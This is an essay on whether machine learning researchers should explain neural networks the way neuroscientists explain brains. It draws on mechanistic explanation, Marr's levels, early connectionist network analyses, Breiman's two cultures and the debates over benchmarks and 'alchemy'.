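# Whether machine learning researchers should aim to explain neural networks as neuroscientists aim to explain brains

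## What the question asks, and what counts as explaining a brain

Neuroscientists try to explain how the parts of a brain produce sight, memory and movement. Machine learning researchers build programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules, and most judge a program by how well it performs. Many of these programs are artificial neural networks, whose design is loosely based on the brain. Some researchers work on interpretability, the attempt to explain what such a network computes and why it behaves as it does. People disagree about whether more of the field should join them. The answer depends partly on what counts as an explanation, which neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued about in the case of the brain.

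### How a trained network works

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, define a deep neural network (DNN) as a set of artificial neurons in several layers, with connections whose weights come from training on data. Each neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, either from the input or from other neurons, and multiplies each by a weight, which is the strength of that connection. It adds up the results together with a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

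a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f turns every negative total into zero and leaves positive totals alone. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 0.5 and 1, with weights 2 and −0.5 and no bias. The total is 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. If the second weight were −3, the total would be −2, so the activation would be zero. In a network that labels photographs, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last activations are scores for labels such as "cat".

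Training sets the weights, which usually start random. A training program runs examples through the network and measures the error of the output as a single number, the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Engineers choose the arrangement of the neurons, the data and the measure of error, but they don't choose the individual weights or write down a method for telling a cat from a dog.

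The makers of a network can print every weight and still not know how it does its task. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that a trained network is completely transparent in one sense, because anyone with access can read all its parameters and activations and the exact function it computes. Whether it is a "black box" depends on what one wants to know. The weights are enough to calculate the output for a given photograph, but they don't, on their own, show which properties of the photograph determined that output, or by what steps.

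Size makes this worse. Thompson discusses Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording's proposal that people can only reason about compact systems, so any real understanding of a network must compress into something like a textbook. Thompson does not accept this as a limit on explanation, because a true explanation would stay true even if nobody could follow it, and networks become easier to follow as researchers develop better tools. But Thompson grants that an explanation has no impact until at least some people can understand it, and a researcher who wants to repair a network must be one of them.

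### Prediction, control and explanation

The debate often mixes the aims of predicting what a system will do, controlling what it does, and explaining why it does it. A good predictor may not be a cause. For example, taking a drug for Parkinson's disease is a strong sign that someone has the disease, but the drug didn't cause it.

According to the Parkinson's Foundation's *Levodopa*, levodopa is the most effective treatment for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease and works by turning into dopamine in the brain. It can also cause extra, involuntary movements, called dyskinesia. *Factors Associated With Dyskinesia in Parkinson's Disease in Mainland China* found that patients with dyskinesia responded better to the drug than those without it. A doctor who noticed these movements would therefore have some reason to expect the drug to relieve the other symptoms.

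The involuntary movements do not cause the relief, however. *The Hospitalist* describes an experiment on mice that lacked a gene called RasGRP1. On levodopa, these mice had far fewer involuntary movements than ordinary mice, yet the drug still eased their parkinsonian symptoms. Anyone who used the movements to predict relief would have been wrong about these mice. The dose is a likelier link between the two effects. *Predictors of motor complications in early Parkinson's disease* reports that the levodopa dose strongly predicts involuntary movements, and that lower doses control symptoms less well.

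The side effect is not even a reliable predictor. *Spontaneous locomotor activity and L-DOPA-induced dyskinesia are not linked* found no relation in rats between the severity of dyskinesia and how much the animals moved spontaneously, and suggests that two separate mechanisms are at work.

Knowledge of causes is more useful for control than knowledge of correlations. An enzyme can convert the Parkinson's drug levodopa to dopamine before it reaches the brain, causing side effects such as nausea. Doctors therefore give levodopa with carbidopa, which blocks the enzyme. Carbidopa does nothing for the disease itself, as the physician Andrew Feigin explains in the Parkinson's Foundation's *Feeling Nausea with Parkinson's*. Someone who knew only that nausea and relief from symptoms tend to occur together would have had no reason to look for such a drug.

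Control does not always require a deep explanation, though. The philosopher Carl Craver gives the example of Snell's law, the formula for how far light bends when it passes from water into glass. One can use the formula to steer a beam without knowing why light bends. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) still treats control as a mark of understanding, because an explanation covers more cases by showing why a regularity holds, and so when it would change or fail. He takes from the philosopher James Woodward the idea that a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

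The word "explain" adds to the confusion, because statisticians say a model "explains" variance when its output tracks the data. Thompson gives the example of a network trained to classify natural sounds. Its activations may match recordings from the auditory brain better than any hand-designed model does, and a paper could report that it "explains" more variance. Critics reply that nobody understands the brain or the network. Colaço and colleagues accept that networks can predict how biological neurons in the visual system will respond to new images, but treat whether the networks explain anything as a separate question.

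### What a mechanism is

In much of neuroscience, explaining something means describing its mechanism. In an influential 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that together they regularly produce the thing to be explained. A list of parts is therefore not enough, and neither is a formula that predicts correctly without describing the mechanism.

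Craver's main case is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a biological neuron sends along its fibre. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current across the fibre's membrane:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The four terms stand for charge building up on the membrane, the flow of potassium, the flow of sodium, and a small leak of other ions. V is the voltage, and n, m and h are quantities that change with voltage and time and set how easily potassium and sodium pass. From this one equation Hodgkin and Huxley could derive the shape, threshold and speed of the pulse. They won a Nobel Prize for the work, but they insisted that their equations for how the membrane lets ions through were only an empirical description, and that quite different equations would probably have predicted the behaviour as well.

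Craver thinks Hodgkin and Huxley were right. Their equations described how the membrane's permeability changed, but not what changed it. Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others later worked out that it changes because proteins in the membrane form channels that open and close. Before that, Hodgkin and Huxley had what Craver calls a "how-possibly" model, which described parts that could produce the pulse, with no evidence that those parts existed. Interpretability researchers constantly use the words "encode", "process" and "represent", which Craver warns can hide a gap in an explanation so well that researchers forget it is there.

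Craver lists several signs that a part is real rather than a convenient fiction, among them that independent methods detect it. To show that a part matters to the behaviour in question, he recommends experiments in both directions. A researcher can change the part and watch the whole, for example by blocking the sodium channels and observing how the rise of the pulse changes. The researcher can also change the whole and watch the part, for example by injecting current into the cell and observing how the channels conduct differently. Both interventions give a kind of evidence that passive recording cannot. Craver notes that each has known problem cases and advises using several techniques together.

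Not everyone accepts that explanation in neuroscience has to take this form. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argued that a mathematical model explains only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replied with a model that explains without meeting this requirement. As Thompson describes the case, biological neurons with very different molecules can share the same pattern of firing, and one simplified model shows why the molecular differences do not matter. The objection also applies to artificial networks, since two networks can have different weights and behave alike. A full inventory of either network would not explain why they do.

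A mechanistic explanation also does not have to go down to the smallest parts. According to a review of Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks lower-level detail can clutter an explanation that already works.

### Marr's levels, and how the brain holds the eyes still

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that any system that processes information must be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it applies. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) combines these levels with the idea of mechanism. It treats the computation as the thing to be explained, and the algorithm together with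 the parts that carry it out as the mechanism that explains it. On this view, neither an inventory of biological neurons and their connections nor a printout of a trained network's weights is a mechanism, because neither includes the algorithm.

The system that holds the eyes still is small enough to work through. After the eyes turn to one side, elastic tissue pulls them back towards the centre, so the muscles need a steady signal to keep them in place. But the command that moves the eyes is a short burst of activity, whose strength sets how fast they move. The brain therefore has to turn a brief signal about speed into a lasting signal about position.

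At the computational level, the system adds up velocity over time, because the sum of all past movements is the current position. Its purpose is to keep the gaze steady, and with it the image on the retina. The algorithm keeps a running total, adding each new command to the stored value and leaving that value unchanged between commands.

The implementation is harder, because a typical biological neuron loses its activity within a fraction of a second once its input stops. Neuroscientists think that a group of cells in the brainstem gets round this by exciting one another, so that feedback replaces what leaks away. In the simplest version a single number r stands for the activity of the group:

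τ dr/dt = −r + wr + u

Here u is the incoming command, w is the strength of the feedback, and τ is the time a cell takes to lose most of its activity when left alone. If w is exactly 1, the leak and the feedback cancel, and the activity r stays where the last command left it. If w is slightly less than 1, the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is a tenth of a second, the eyes hold their position for about a second when w is 0.9 and about ten seconds when w is 0.99. If w is above 1, the activity grows without limit. One difficulty with the theory is that the feedback has to be very precise.

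The activity of a group of cells can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per cell. The points where the activity can rest form a line, with one point for each position of the eyes. If a disturbance pushes the activity off the line, it returns to the line, while a new command moves it along the line to another resting point. Theorists call this arrangement a line attractor.

By Craver's two tests, these brainstem cells belong to the mechanism. Damaging them makes the gaze drift back towards the centre after each movement, so changing the part changes the whole. When an animal looks somewhere new, the cells settle at a new steady rate, so changing the whole also changes the part. These results do not prove that feedback sustains the cells' activity, because slow processes inside each cell could also sustain it and would give the same results. To decide between the two accounts, an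 experimenter would have to weaken the connections while leaving the cells intact.

Van Bree discusses a related case, a model of how monkeys judge which way a field of dots is moving. Cells in one visual area respond to leftward or rightward motion. Cells in a second area add up the difference over time, and the animal moves its eyes once the total passes a threshold. The model predicted the monkeys' choices, their reaction times and the activity of the cells. Van Bree counts it as a mechanistic model because it ties each step to particular cells. By Craver's standard, the support he describes is incomplete, because it is a match between predicted and recorded activity, and the intervention he discusses is imagined.

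### Four questions in one

Whether machine learning researchers should aim for this kind of explanation is really four questions, and different evidence bears on each.

Trained networks are in some ways easier to study than brains, because a researcher can record every neuron, set any activation to zero and run the same input again. It is still uncertain whether the parts found this way add up to an explanation that people can follow, and whether the evidence singles out one explanation when several would fit. Researchers have traced circuits inside trained networks since 2020, so there are results to judge.

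Whether explanation is worth the effort depends on why we want it. Craver defends it largely on the grounds that it is useful for control. If that is the reason, we have to compare explanation with methods that take less effort and predict or change a network's behaviour without explaining how it works. That comparison will not persuade someone who values understanding for its own sake.

Even if explaining neural networks as neuroscientists aim to explain brains is important, it does not follow that every machine learning researcher should work on it. A specialised group, neuroscientists, or the companies that train the largest networks could do the work, and who should do it depends on skills, access and money.

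It is unclear whether neuroscience is the right model for explaining neural networks. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*, note that researchers in artificial intelligence and neuroscience mean different things by "interpretability", and neuroscience's record of explaining brains is mixed. Thompson distinguishes accounts of how a system's parts produce its behaviour from accounts of the causes that led up to it. Much of the history needed for the second kind of explanation is out of reach for a brain, but a trained network's data and training procedure are recorded and available, at least to the people who built it.

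## 1986 to 2001: the first trained networks, and the charge that a network is not a theory

Many of the first people to look inside trained networks were studying the human mind. They called themselves connectionists and used networks as models of how people read, remember and reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, they hoped to do without the formal rules and sentence-like representations that other theories of the mind relied on. They wanted to know what a network had learned, as well as how well it performed, in case people had learned the same thing.

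Engineers had trained simple networks since around 1960, but had no good way to train hidden neurons, the ones between the input and the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described a way to do this. Their procedure, back-propagation, works backwards from the error at the output to adjust the weights in every layer. Nobody specifies what a hidden neuron should respond to, so researchers who want to know have to find out after training.

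### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to activate the output neurons for the right people. For "Colin" and "has-aunt", these were the neurons for Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input did not show which people were similar. These 24 neurons fed a layer of six, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers.

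The trees contained 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated the procedure from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

That is a very small test, and the six neurons are more informative. Hinton examined the weights from each person to these neurons. One neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with a middling activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Neither generation nor branch appeared in the input. Most of the neurons ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two trees were encoded similarly, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. In all four test cases, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the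 wrong family, which fits this account. None of the six neurons encoded sex, probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer.

Hinton had altered the training to make the weights easier to read. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This had a side effect. Shrinking the weights works like a penalty on the sum of their squares, and two neurons with half-sized weights incur a smaller penalty than one neuron with full-sized weights:

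(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w² < w²

Two neurons therefore sometimes developed very similar weights and shared a job that one could have done. Someone reading the weights could easily think the task required both.

Hinton compared the network's learning to a scientist's search for useful categories, such as "acid" and "salt". He thought the comparison was limited because scientists would not normally accept a theory made up of a huge number of statistical "laws" that needed heavy computation to make a prediction. He also noted that nobody had a theory, at Marr's computational level, of how a system should generalise from examples.

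### NETtalk and the structure of English spelling

Reading weights one by one stops working in larger networks. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, analysed NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. It takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed had 80 hidden neurons and 18,629 weights. They estimated that storing those weights would take about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly two million for their 20,012-word dictionary. A version with 120 hidden neurons got 90% of the sounds in the dictionary right, so it must have found regularities in the spelling.

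A few hidden neurons had an obvious role (one responded only to vowels), but most took part in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the activity of all 80 together. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced like "s", they averaged the activation of every hidden neuron. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, or 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering program joined the nearest points into groups, then joined the nearest groups, until it had built a tree. The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants.

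Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different and no neuron in one network could be matched with a neuron in another, but the trees were nearly the same. They concluded that the detailed wiring of the cerebral cortex may not reveal much about its function, and that neuroscientists should look for groups of cells instead. That is a lot to infer from three small networks trained on the same words. The output code also described each sound by features such as its place in the mouth, so similar sounds already had similar target outputs.

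In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) removed this second problem by giving each sound its own output neuron. Vowels and consonants still separated almost completely, and the vowels now grouped by tongue position. If this grouping affected the network's behaviour, the network should confuse neighbouring vowels more often than distant ones. Its mistakes roughly followed this pattern, although the statistical tests narrowly missed significance.

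Rosenberg then went back to the dictionary and found much of the same pattern in the spelling. For example, speakers make the vowels in "boot" and "book" with the tongue high and towards the back of the mouth, and the dictionary spells each with "o" about half the time and "u" the other half. English tends to spell similar vowels in similar ways, a regularity that Rosenberg believed nobody had described before. He could not have explained the arrangement of the hidden neurons from the weights alone, because much of the reason for it lay in the training data.

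### Sentences, and cells in the monkey brain

Jeffrey Elman studied a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activations back in along with the next input and so carries information from one word to the next:

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current word, hₜ is the list of hidden activations after that word, and W and U are tables of weights. In 1991 Elman trained such a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial version of English. Predicting "chase" or "chases" correctly required keeping track of whether the subject was singular or plural, even when a long clause separated it from the verb.

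Elman looked for this memory with principal component analysis. The method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Elman plotted the activity along one such direction after each word, so that each sentence formed a path. Along the second component, the paths for "boy hears boy" and "boys hear boys" differed according to whether the subject was singular or plural. This is good evidence that the activations contained that information. Showing that the network used that direction to predict verbs would require shifting the activity along it and checking whether the predicted verb changed.

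In 1988, David Zipser and Richard Andersen compared a network directly with a brain. To locate an object relative to its head, an animal has to combine the position of the image on the retina with the direction of the eyes. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the left and an object is 30 degrees to the right of the point of gaze, the object is 10 degrees to the right of straight ahead. Some cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys respond to objects at a particular place on the retina, and the direction of the eyes scales the response up or down. Zipser and Andersen trained a network to work out an object's position relative to the head, and its hidden neurons came to respond in much the same way as these cells.

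The result makes these puzzling cells look like a natural intermediate step in the calculation. It does not show that the monkey's brain does the calculation the same way, so in Craver's terms the network is a how-possibly model. It also does not show how the cells acquired their properties, because the network learned by back-propagation, which Hinton had already described as "quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain". Whether a match in activity amounts to an explanation later became a central dispute in neuroscience.

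### McCloskey's charge and Seidenberg's reply

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they can help people develop theories. His main example was a network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained to read words aloud. They claimed that a single network could do the work that other psychologists divided between a mental dictionary and a set of spelling rules. McCloskey's argument goes roughly like this:

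1. A theory of reading has to say what readers represent and how they get from print to sound.
2. Researchers can train a network that reads as people do without knowing how it does so.
3. General principles, such as the idea that knowledge is spread over many weights, do not fill this gap, because they are equally true of networks that read badly.
4. A network that reads as people do therefore does not explain reading until someone can say how the network works.

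McCloskey imagined a sealed box that pronounced words just as people do. Psychologists would be impressed by the box, but they would not call it a theory. He thought that networks could be used like laboratory animals, which are easier to experiment on than people but still need explaining. His argument does not require networks to be impossible to analyse, and people went on analysing them. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, applied four statistical methods to a single reading network. Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, later asked what networks are if they are not theories, and why psychologists should pay attention to them.

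Seidenberg replied in 1993 and, according to Goldsmith (1998), borrowed a distinction from Noam Chomsky between descriptive theories, which organise experimental results into generalisations, and explanatory theories, which derive the results from broader principles that have support elsewhere. For Seidenberg, the theory of reading consisted of general principles of learning and representation, together with the facts of English spelling. The trained network showed, without anyone having to decode its weights, that these were enough to produce the behaviour.

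McCloskey's argument depends on the first premise, that a theory must describe the steps from print to sound. Seidenberg can reject it, because he offers an account of why a reader comes to behave in a certain way. But he must then assume that the network reads well because of the general principles and not because of some incidental choice by its programmers.

The reading network tested that premise. The 1989 version pronounced invented words such as "slint" much worse than people do. David Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and others later brought the performance close to the human level by changing how the network coded letters and sounds while keeping the general principles, so those principles had not been enough to determine the behaviour. But the new designers did understand why the earlier version had failed. Its code represented the same letter differently depending on the letters around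 it, so what the network learned about a letter in one word often didn't transfer to another. They worked this out by thinking about the code and the training, which is closer to the kind of explanation Seidenberg wanted.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

Researchers tried to write down the whole procedure that some recurrent networks followed as a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. The automaton below starts in state A, reads a string of 0s and 1s, and accepts the string unless it contains three 0s in a row.

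| State | What it records | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no 0 just before | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 just before | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s just before | D | A | yes |
| D | three 0s in a row at some point | D | D | no |

The string 1001 takes the machine through A, B, C and back to A, so it accepts. The string 10001 takes it to D, where it stays.

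Lee Giles and colleagues in 1992, and Christian Omlin and Giles in 1996, trained recurrent networks to classify strings by rules of this kind and then tried to recover the rules from the networks. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with activations between 0 and 1. Dividing each range at 0.5 gives four boxes. The researcher starts the network, feeds it a 0 or a 1, and notes which box the activations land in, then repeats this from every new box until no more appear. They then mark each box "accept" or "reject" according to the network's output and merge boxes that behave identically. If the extraction works, the result is a table like the one above.

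An extracted automaton comes much closer to what McCloskey asked for than a clustering tree does, because it gives an algorithm that anyone can run on new strings. But it often classified long strings better than the network it came from. Small errors in a network's activations can build up over a long string, while an automaton is always in one definite state. In those cases, the automaton described the rule that the network had roughly learned well, but it was a slightly inaccurate description of the network itself.

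In 1994 John Kolen raised a more serious objection, that the states depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries between boxes, and that two sets of activations in the same box may lead to different behaviour later. A finer grid reduces this problem but may produce a different automaton, so the evidence may fit more than one machine. The number of possible boxes also grows quickly with the number of neurons. Ten neurons with three intervals each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, boxes. The method worked on small artificial languages, which were far simpler than the task NETtalk learned. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the method, along with the work of Hinton and Elman, as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact.

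### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had a similar argument about prediction and explanation in 2001, when Leo Breiman published *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs x into outputs y. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume a simple form for what happens inside, such as

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + noise

Most statisticians estimated a model's coefficients from data and then interpreted them as facts about nature. A small minority treated the process that generated the data as unknown. They looked for any algorithm that predicted outcomes well and judged it by its accuracy on new data, the standard that machine learning benchmarks made dominant after 2012.

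Breiman thought that the first approach had led statisticians to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions, and had kept them away from interesting problems that simple models could not handle. Part of the trouble was that many models may fit the same data about equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and several choices may predict almost equally well while leading to different conclusions about which variables matter. A model that is easy to read may therefore be only one of many candidates.

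His other complaint was about accuracy. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, a standard statistical model made the wrong prediction about survival 17.4% of the time. Breiman's random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Nobody can read a whole forest, so Breiman studied it by shuffling the values of one measurement among the patients and counting how many extra mistakes the forest made. He concluded that statisticians should aim for reliable information about nature, and that an accurate model can provide it even if people cannot follow how it works. Shuffling shows which inputs the forest depends on but not what it does with them, so this would not have satisfied McCloskey.

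The journal printed replies from other statisticians. Bradley Efron objected that the point of science is to open black boxes and understand what is inside. He also warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise. David Cox said he would rather start from a scientific question than from data. He argued that prediction becomes much less secure when conditions change and nobody understands the underlying process. His example was the question of how many fewer cancers there would be if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A model can be very accurate about patients under current medical practice and still give the wrong answer to that question.

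## 2012 to 2022: how benchmark competition shaped research priorities

Breiman wanted statisticians to judge an algorithm by its accuracy on new data. Machine learning researchers turned that test into a public contest. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed test data and a scoring rule, so people can compare two methods by their scores.

The best-known contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then used them to label test pictures whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per picture, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a deep neural network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly all the leading entries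 were deep networks.

### How a benchmark works as an incentive

Researchers could accept the result without understanding Krizhevsky's network, which is a strength of benchmarks. Many had distrusted neural networks, partly because no theory guaranteed that training would succeed. The contest gave them a reason to change their minds that did not depend on theory.

The same features make a benchmark a strong incentive. A student knows what will count as progress and can quickly test whether an idea works. A reviewer with many papers to read can look at one table. Whoever tops a public ranking also gets credit, even if the lead is small and nobody knows the reason for it.

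Explanations of neural networks have no score comparable to benchmark accuracy. People can label photographs in advance, but nobody has an answer key for how a network tells cats from dogs, because that is what the research is trying to find out. Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the network's outputs on new pictures would give full marks to a copy of the network, which explains nothing. A penalty for length would rule out the copy, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy a shorter explanation is worth. It also makes little sense to rank good explanations of different behaviours against each other.

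Checking an explanation also takes longer. By Craver's standard, a reviewer should look for interventions on the proposed parts and evidence against rival accounts, and each new explanation needs its own experiments.

### What highly cited papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied which qualities researchers appeal to when they present their work. They selected 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. This produced more than 3,500 annotated sentences and a list of 59 values.

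Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Neither understanding nor interpretability was among these top six, so each appeared in at most 77% of the papers. Some of the papers did give understanding as their motive, for example understanding how multi-layer networks work in theory.

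The percentages show what share of papers mention a value, not how much the value matters to their authors. A paper, or even a single sentence, can count towards both performance and understanding. One sentence filed under performance reads "it is worth examining why this combination of priors results in superior performance".

Such annotation involves judgement. Pairs of annotators read 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences, but only moderately about which values each paper contained (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more about which values were most common, and that ranking is what matters here.

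Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers, so their figures are better evidence of what the field rewards than of what a typical researcher does. The figures also suggest that the preference for performance is older than the ImageNet result. At most four of the 100 papers did not mention performance, so nearly all of those from 2008 and 2009 must have mentioned it. However, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

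*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance influences what other researchers work on, pushing the field further towards performance. This is plausible, but a count of values cannot show that it happened. Researchers also still value understanding. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers read 100 abstracts from across computer science and listed ten popular values, one of which was understanding a phenomenon and grounding the work in theory.

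### Lipton and Steinhardt's four faults

Many papers with a strong benchmark result also try to explain why the method works. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argued that these explanations are often poor. They described four faults, with examples from their own papers and those of researchers they admired.

**Speculation presented as explanation.** Their main example is batch normalisation, a step that rescales a neuron's activations during training. For each batch of examples, it subtracts the neuron's average activation μ and divides by the spread σ:

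â = (a − μ)/σ

Networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales hidden activations, usually train faster. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of hidden activations during training. They did not say how to measure these changes, but later papers repeated the explanation as an established fact. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation by adding random noise after the rescaling, so that the distributions changed even more than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained faster than the unnormalised one.

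Researchers sometimes failed to find the source of an improvement. Several papers had reported better language models and credited new network designs. Gábor Melis and colleagues then tuned the settings of old and new designs with equal care, and a design that had hardly changed since 1997 scored best. The usual way to avoid this mistake is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one element of a method, retrain, and measure how far the score falls. Such a study can show that an extra layer adds two points to the score without showing what the layer does. Interpretability researchers instead use "ablation" to mean silencing part of a network after training.

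Some papers included mathematics that impressed readers more than it clarified the work. The paper that introduced Adam, a very popular training procedure, included a theorem about convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl and going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did little to explain why Adam worked so well there. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Lipton recalled that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper of his needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not endorsing it.

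Researchers used the name "reading comprehension" for a task in which a program answers questions about news stories. Danqi Chen and colleagues examined the questions and found that a program could answer 73% of them from a single sentence, and that only 2% required several sentences. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of comprehension than the name suggests.

Lipton and Steinhardt did not count how often these faults occur, and they said they were speculating that the faults were becoming more common. They suspected that the field had grown faster since 2012 than its supply of experienced reviewers, and that people had begun to excuse weak arguments when the results were strong. Conferences review a paper in a single round, so a reviewer who sees a high benchmark score and a doubtful explanation has to accept both or reject both.

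"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" considers the objection that careful work slows a field down. Krizhevsky's 2012 paper combined several techniques without testing each one, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive, and the result so important, that waiting for the tests may not have been worth it. "Troubling Trends" replies that most of the checks it recommends take only a few extra days. Another objection was that the people who build systems need not be the ones who work out why they succeed. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it requires the field to give credit for explaining systems as well as building them.

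### Alchemy and the steam engine

The best-known argument about these habits began in December 2017 at the conference now called NeurIPS, where Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. His central claim was that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the speech as saying that the field was relying on more and more tricks that worked well but people understood very poorly. Batch normalisation was one of Rahimi's examples. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

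Other researchers recognised the problem, including François Chollet, also of Google. He described people using a favourite method to choose a learning rate (how much a network changes after each mistake) without knowing why that method was better than others (MindBlog, 2018, quoting a report in *Science*). Rahimi wanted more ablation studies, and analyses that break down a score to see whether a gain in one area has caused a loss in another.

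Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days. In *Yann Lecun's comment of Ali Rahimi's speech* (2017), he agreed that understanding is valuable but called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built a device before anyone had a theory of how it worked. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees.

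The dates in the history of the steam engine support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put thermodynamics into something like its modern form around 1850. Engineers therefore built and sold steam engines for more than a century without the theory.

They still used explanations, though. In the 1760s James Watt repaired a small model of Newcomen's engine that ran out of steam after a few strokes. The engine worked by filling a cylinder with steam and then spraying in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. Watt measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume. The cold water was also cooling the metal, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. He moved the condensing to a separate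 vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and his engines used less than half as much coal as Newcomen's.

Watt had explained the waste by identifying the parts responsible and what they did, which is close to what Craver means by a mechanism. He needed experiments on a working machine, and he did not need thermodynamics. Carnot's theory told engineers something different. It implied that the temperatures of the hot and cold parts of an engine, measured from absolute zero, set a limit on its efficiency:

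maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), no engine can turn more than about 21% of its heat into work. Hotter steam can raise this limit, but better parts cannot. Theory sometimes comes before the invention. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed a new kind of engine in the 1890s. LeCun also correctly listed radio as older than information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any.

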